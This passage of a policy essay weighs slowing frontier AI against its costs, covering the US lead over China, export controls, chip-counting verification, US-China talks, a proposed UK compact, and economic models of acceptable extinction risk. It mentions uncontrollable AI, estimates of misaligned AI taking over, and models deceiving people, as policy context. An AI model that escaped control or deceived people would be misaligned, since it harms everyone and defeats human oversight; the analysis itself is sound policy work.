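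Some supporters of limits accept part of this argument. Barnett (2026) works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, but he warns in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

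If American models are the most capable, the first system that nobody can control will probably be American too, so slowing American developers would delay the danger even if rivals kept going. Slowing down helps only until a rival catches up, so the leading country can slow down by about as much as it is ahead.

### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index and counts how many months Chinese models take to match the score of the best American model. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models were only about three months behind the best models of any kind. In December 2025 the British testing institute AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind.

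These figures differ partly because they compare different groups and use different tasks. Open-weight models include American ones, and Meta's probably helped to keep the open-weight gap short in 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind. AISI tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks, and a model that does well on exam questions may still fail at those. The gap in hacking ability could therefore be longer than the general one, or shorter if somebody trained an open model specifically to hack.

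These estimates also compare only models that the public can use. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their strongest models in 2026, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer than the public one. The estimates predate the newest American and Chinese models. A lead of 6 to 12 months is a reasonable working assumption, but it could be shorter.

### What a 90-day wait would cost

Suppose American developers must wait the full 90 days that Amodei suggests before a new model helps to build the next one. If all American progress stopped during each wait and Chinese developers kept their pace, each new generation of models would shorten the American lead by about three months, so two generations would use up a six-month lead.

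But engineers could keep making progress with older models during the wait. The time lost depends on how much the new model would have helped them. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, 90 days of work with the old model would have taken 90/*s* days with the new one. The developer loses the difference, 90 × (1 − 1/*s*) days, in each wait.

| Speed of research with the new model | Days lost per wait | Share of a 6-month lead used in a year (one generation / two) | Share of a 12-month lead used in a year (one generation / two) |
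|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 18 | 10% / 20% | 5% / 10% |
| Twice as fast | 45 | 25% / 50% | 12.5% / 25% |
| Three times as fast | 60 | 33% / 67% | 17% / 33% |
| No work possible without it | 90 | 50% / 100% | 25% / 50% |

These losses would add up over the years unless American developers rebuilt their lead another way. The wait sets developers back only a little while AI contributes little to research. It sets them back most when AI does much of the research, which is also when supporters think the wait matters most. Even when the setback is small, the wait has some value because testers get 90 days to examine the model before developers use it to help build another.

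Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, so the United States could not slow down for that long on its own and stay ahead. It would need a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both. Amodei proposes pursuing both.

### Making the lead longer

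Export controls are the main way to lengthen the lead. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The best chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

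In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and should not squander it. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, the company attributes China's ability to stay close to loopholes in export controls and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they dealt with both. HODL FM reports that the company expects such a lead to make cooperation with China on safety more likely. Even two full 90-day stoppages in one year would use up only about a quarter of a 24-month lead.

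Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these controls would hold back, so its forecast comes from an interested party. The controls could also backfire. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. He thinks they are many years behind, but he was defending the policy when he said so. If China becomes self-sufficient, the United States will lose its influence over how many chips Chinese developers have.

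The controls also depend on other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes equipment that chip factories need, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has rejected an American bill to restrict such exports further. He said export controls are for the Netherlands to decide, according to a South China Morning Post report that the Egyptian site El Balad relayed.

Chinese companies could also use distillation to copy a new model's abilities during the 90-day waiting period, when the developer could sell the model but the developer's own engineers could not yet use it. Delaying the release would slow the copiers too, but customers would also have to wait.

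### A race that nobody wins

Some supporters of limits reject the idea that a country could win this race, because a system that nobody can control would harm the country that built it first along with everybody else. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten the whole world wherever it was developed.

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that restrictions on AI are unlikely to hold until China, the United States and the main laboratories negotiate together. He compares competition over AI to the nuclear arms race. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to show where nuclear technology could lead by publicly describing a cobalt bomb, which might produce enough fallout to make the Earth uninhabitable. Rival states eventually started to negotiate limits, but Strand does not conclude that one country should slow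 down alone.

This reply persuades only governments that believe in the danger, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good". A government that does believe in the danger may still want to go first if it trusts itself to be more careful than its rival. A country can also lose a great deal even if nobody loses control of AI, for instance if its rival gets better weapons. The reply is therefore a strong reason to seek an agreement but a weaker reason to slow down alone.

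### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials do not accept that their country is the obstacle to a slowdown. In September the Chinese government called the American appeals for one "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

The complaint has some substance. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing could see that as a request to help with safety while accepting a permanent disadvantage. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would also preserve the American lead, so China has less to gain from it unless Chinese leaders fear the technology itself.

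Rivals may fear AI to some extent. On 19 November, President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, considers managing the risks of military AI urgent because armed forces already use it.

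Xi talks more often about access. In July he called for wider use of open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. This would help poorer countries, but it would also spread Chinese technology.

China already regulates AI services offered to the public more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before releasing a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules mainly govern what a chatbot may say, and they require content to reflect "core socialist values". They exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they would not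 stop a Chinese laboratory from using a new model to build its successor. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

People also disagree about whether China is racing towards the same goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy should use AI, but none for superintelligence. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company aims for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A government focused on applications might lose little by accepting a limit on the most advanced systems, but it might also see no reason to accept one.

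### Counting chips

Neither country will slow down for long unless it can check that the other is doing the same. Training is the easiest stage to check because it takes so much equipment. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres.

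Barnett describes an agreement in which states would ban training above a set amount of computation. They would track new chips from the factory and move large groups of existing ones into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would show whether somebody was training a model or only running one, and foreign inspectors could visit. Satellite images and electricity records would help find hidden sites. If states did not trust the devices, they could switch off chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

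These methods suit Amodei's plan less well than Barnett's. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but countries could more easily verify each other's compliance with a cap. An inspector can count chips, but would find it much harder to tell whether a Chinese engineer had used a new model to help develop the next one. Only someone with access to the company's records could check that, and China is unlikely to admit American evaluators to its laboratories.

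Barnett argues that governments may soon lose the ability to monitor AI training. Smuggled chips leave no official record, and researchers are learning to train models across many small sites. Better methods also cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates he cites. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,200 four years from now at the slowest of these rates. At the fastest, it would take about 28 two years from now, too few for inspectors to find reliably.

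Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training comes too late. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a country has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now by locating existing chips, putting tracking devices in new ones and keeping chip-making equipment in few countries. He says nobody knows at what point a ban would come too late.

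He says these preparations would cost relatively little, but some would restrict ordinary inventors. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large providers instead. A start-up would then depend on a company that could cut it off. An actual agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, which academics and small companies that cannot afford the largest data centres often do. It would therefore take away more of people's creative power than any of Amodei's five principles, which do not restrict research outside the frontier companies.

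### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments are far from any such agreement. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides did not even use the same name for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

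Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, such as an agent breaking into systems in the other country. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to make such reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship currently allows.

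Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. That agreement does not limit how capable companies can make their AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the site gathers news from elsewhere and gives no details of the guardrails, so its report deserves caution.

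The new chip restrictions, which came three days before the meeting, caused friction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December.

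### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that the prime minister first offered in September to act as an "honest broker" for a global deal during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. AISI had written to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

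The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what Burnham calls a "Manchester Compact". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check the developers' work. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham has also offered other countries AISI's help with testing models.

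The G20 suits this plan because the United States and China are both members. Xi's words about human control are also close to Burnham's. But the four guardrails include no limit on training, no threshold and no way for one state to check another, so a government could sign them without slowing AI development. They would still be useful if they led to common rules on reporting incidents, which the hotline between Washington and Beijing also needs.

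Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, but bdnews24's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he thinks that is too long to wait. AISI is therefore due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. American support looks doubtful. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. It also contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

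## How can the cost of delay be weighed against the risk?

Slowing AI down postpones the cures it might bring but leaves more time to make it safe. Nobody can know in advance how many deaths slowing down or speeding up would cause, so the choice depends partly on the rule people use to decide under uncertainty.

### Rules for deciding without knowing

Economists usually start with expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives counts as 80 million deaths. With this method, both sides have to state numbers that others can dispute, but it works badly when the numbers are guesses, and an enormous stake can outweigh everything else. If a disaster would also prevent a trillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts as much as a thousand certain deaths today, yet few people would let a thousand people die on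 the basis of a guessed probability.

Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm justifies restraint even before the harm is proven. The principle can be applied without estimating probabilities, and it suits irreversible harms. But restraint can also cause serious harm. Patients may die while they wait for a drug, or a less careful country may take the lead in AI. The principle forbids both slowing down and going ahead if it is applied to every danger, so its users have to choose which dangers to apply it to.

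Permissionless innovation requires those who want restrictions to prove their case. This works when harm is small and visible, but there may be no conclusive proof of a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. The precautionary principle instead requires developers to prove that their technology is safe. When neither side can prove much, as with the long-term dangers of frontier AI, the side with the burden of proof loses under either principle.

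Governments can also keep their options open by building the means to act before deciding whether to use them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, assume that AI capable of transforming society could plausibly arrive within about ten years. They warn that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to start building capacity, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Incident reports, trained evaluators and a register of large chip clusters would fit this approach.

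Testing models during a delay can reduce risk more than delay alone. Suppose half of all new frontier models carry a 10% chance of disaster and half carry 0.1%, and nobody can tell which is which. If developers release them all, the average risk is about 5%. If a three-month test catches half of the dangerous models and developers hold those back, the average risk across all the models falls to about 2.5%. A three-month wait with no test and no safety work would leave it at about 5%.

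This approach is less helpful for deciding when to use the powers it creates. Some decisions have permanent effects either way, since a developer can't take back a published open-weight model and people who die during a pause can't be brought back. Officials may also misuse powers meant for emergencies.

### The deaths in a year of waiting

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose a year's delay holds back a technology that would have prevented all of those deaths. Among people alive today, the delay then saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the technology would have prevented a tenth of deaths, the threshold is 0.075 points.

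The threshold is lower when the disaster is more likely, because the technology saves lives only if the disaster doesn't happen. At a 50% chance of disaster, a year's delay means 30 million fewer expected lives saved, and the threshold falls to about 0.375 percentage points.

The answer depends much more on what people count. The table rests on three further assumptions. Someone saved by the technology gains ten more years of life, while a disaster takes 40 years from the average person. A disaster also prevents 80 billion future people from being born. A milder disaster kills 1% of the population, and humanity then recovers.

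| What counts | Break-even if AI prevents every death | Break-even if AI prevents a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now living | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Their remaining years of life | 0.19 points | 0.019 points |
| Lives of present and future people | 0.07 points | 0.007 points |
| Lives, when the disaster is the milder one | 75 points | 7.5 points |

Counting years of life lost strengthens the case for delay because most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years. That advantage disappears if the technology lets everyone live for many centuries, since a person who dies just before it arrives then loses as much as anyone. Counting future people makes almost any useful delay worthwhile. But preventing the milder disaster can hardly ever justify a delay if AI would have ended all deaths.

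Häggström calculated that Amodei's plan would mean a delay of 12 to 18 months. Counting only people alive now, and assuming AI would end all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 to 1.1 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the cut would need to be about a tenth as large.

### How much is extra income worth?

AI might also make people richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula:

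*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is a person's yearly spending, and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death, which Jones values at zero. The number γ sets how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

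Americans each spend about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so Jones values a year of life at six years' spending. He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. It is worth running as long as the extra growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. With these figures, society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' spending.

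If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that society should stop only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of life equals 7*c* − 1, with today's spending set to 1. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, so society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all in either case. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

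In a second version, the danger comes once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited income justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with infinite income. The gain is a seventh of the total, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of it anyway, so the largest justified risk is 7.1%.

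Longer lives change the answer because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, and their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, an extinction risk of more than one in four could be worth taking.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, Jones's limit for unlimited income at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The break-even table counts future people only as victims of a disaster, which is a limitation because they would also inherit the benefits. A year's delay would reduce those benefits only slightly, however.

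Jones compares using AI with not using it, and assumes that waiting does not make it safer. He says it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can, and then apply calculations like his. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the corrected results include cases where some pause is best.

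Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and that view would lower his limits on acceptable risk. Because extra income matters more to the poor, his model implies that a poor person should accept more risk than a rich one, but a law sets one level of risk for both.

### Learning by waiting, and learning by doing

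People can also learn over time whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

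The two economists find that industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least damage. In their example, people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Their estimate falls with each year that passes without a disaster, reaching about 8% after 20 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

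In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short wait gives up relatively less.

In the model, private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too fast and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a social network could profit from AI-made disinformation that does terrible harm to a democracy. A government can improve on this by temporarily keeping the most sensitive industries from using the technology. That is closer to Lorica's regulation of uses than to Amodei's pacing of development.

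In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay gives people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous but doesn't make it safer. People learn at the same speed whether one industry uses it or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might in practice increase the risk or help people learn. For example, if a hospital discovers a chatbot's mistakes only by using it, postponing its use means finding them later.

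Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. Using a technology teaches people about it but may do permanent harm, while waiting is safer but means going without the benefits. They favour a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, because it works well however a company learns and whatever it wants. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a six-month pause premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

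Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them to prevent those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well.

People learn much more from deployment about frequent mistakes than about rare disasters. A system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

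### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped draw attention to the dangers of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he now makes one of the most detailed arguments against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery, who may die in the operation but will certainly die without it.

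He assumes that people now living have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that age's death rate people would live about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the limit would be 33%.

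Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait, which makes a delay more attractive. Unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow, the best delay in his model is at most a few years. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the advanced system exists, when researchers can test it directly. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Safety tests improve the outcome because developers can release sooner when a system passes and wait longer when it fails. But the tests he models can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

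An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, makes the trade-off easier to see. As Bostrom describes it, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by only the same proportion as that year's other dangers would reduce it. Binder considered dangers to humanity as a whole and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept risks of a few per cent.

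The table applies this rule to three views of what is lost by waiting. It assumes that a successful launch removes the other danger completely and that life before the launch adds little to the total.

| Share of the remaining AI risk that safety work removes each year | Launch at this risk if only extinction counts (0.1% a year from other causes) | Launch at this risk if deaths count at the actual rate (0.75% a year) | Launch at this risk if deaths count at Bostrom's rate (2.5% a year) |
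|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% | 56% |

Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant one-in-40 chance of death each year. At that rate, 200 million people would die in the first year, but he puts the current number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. His models therefore overstate the deaths from a short delay about threefold. The rate is more realistic for a delay of several decades, because the people now living would grow old in the meantime.

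Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive. In the preface to the online version, he says he set aside the analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent. Bostrom also concedes that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer lives would be lost than in a ten-year wait today.

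He also lists ways a pause could make AI more dangerous. Work could move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so progress afterwards would be sudden. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one that was needed, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. The break-even calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk, and these are reasons why it might not.

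### What safety research would have to achieve

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what researchers accomplish during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to enforce two limits at once. The industry's chance of catastrophe must not exceed about 5% a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

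Without new safety knowledge, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the plan fails if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even if the laboratory uses no computing power to build the model.

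Gan's workable plan requires productivity to be at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its normal development schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, development that would have taken half of its chips takes only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

This leaves customers with no service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of what the service would have been worth to them over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start and reduces customers' loss to 4.1%.

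A pause also does little good unless researchers use it for safety work. In this scenario, a laboratory that stops research and uses all its chips to serve customers gains safety knowledge at half the normal speed, while one that moves its research chips to safety work gains it at more than twice the normal speed. Under Gan's plan, much of the learning happens early, so the plan depends on the lessons still applying to much stronger models. Bostrom doubts that early work is the most productive, and Amodei's remark about bacteria also suggests that it may not be.

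Gan takes the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that government limits on risk could cut the 75% risk to about 40%. The scenario therefore assumes that delay works, and nobody has measured whether it does. His formula can still show how much depends on this assumption. The next table shows how much a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk, for three levels of risk at full speed.

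| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Cut if research is as productive as Gan assumes | Cut if it is a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points | 2.9 points |
| 25% | 15 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 3.1 points | 0.4 points |

In his paper on racing laboratories, Gan also describes a case in which delay does harm. If all the danger comes from a powerful model being in use, and none from building a stronger one, going slower can mean more months of exposure.

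### The estimates people have

Experts disagree most visibly about the chance of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider it almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's 75% estimate applies only to development at full speed. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, and Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10% within a decade. These figures cover different events and periods, so averaging them would mean little, and there is no record of past catastrophes to test them against.

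Estimates of the benefit are no more certain. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but his company sells the technology. Bostrom's 1,400 years is an assumption about what superintelligence could do. Acemoglu and Lensman drew on a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in the United States until 2040, well short of the 8 extra points Jones assumed. Economists mostly use a γ of 1 or more, and Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for unlimited income.

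There isn't even a survey of how productive safety research is. A regulator can't work out how long a pause should be from Amodei's view that today's models make such research far more productive.

The break-even figures show which disagreements matter. Suppose someone counts only people now living, puts the risk at 5%, believes safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and expects AI to end all deaths. On those assumptions, a year's pause cuts the risk by 0.4 points, less than the 0.75 needed to break even, so it loses more lives than it saves. Changing any one of the last three assumptions reverses the result. If the risk is 25%, the pause cuts it by 1.7 points. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the pause cuts the risk by 3.1 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the pause needs to cut the risk by only 0.075 points to break even.
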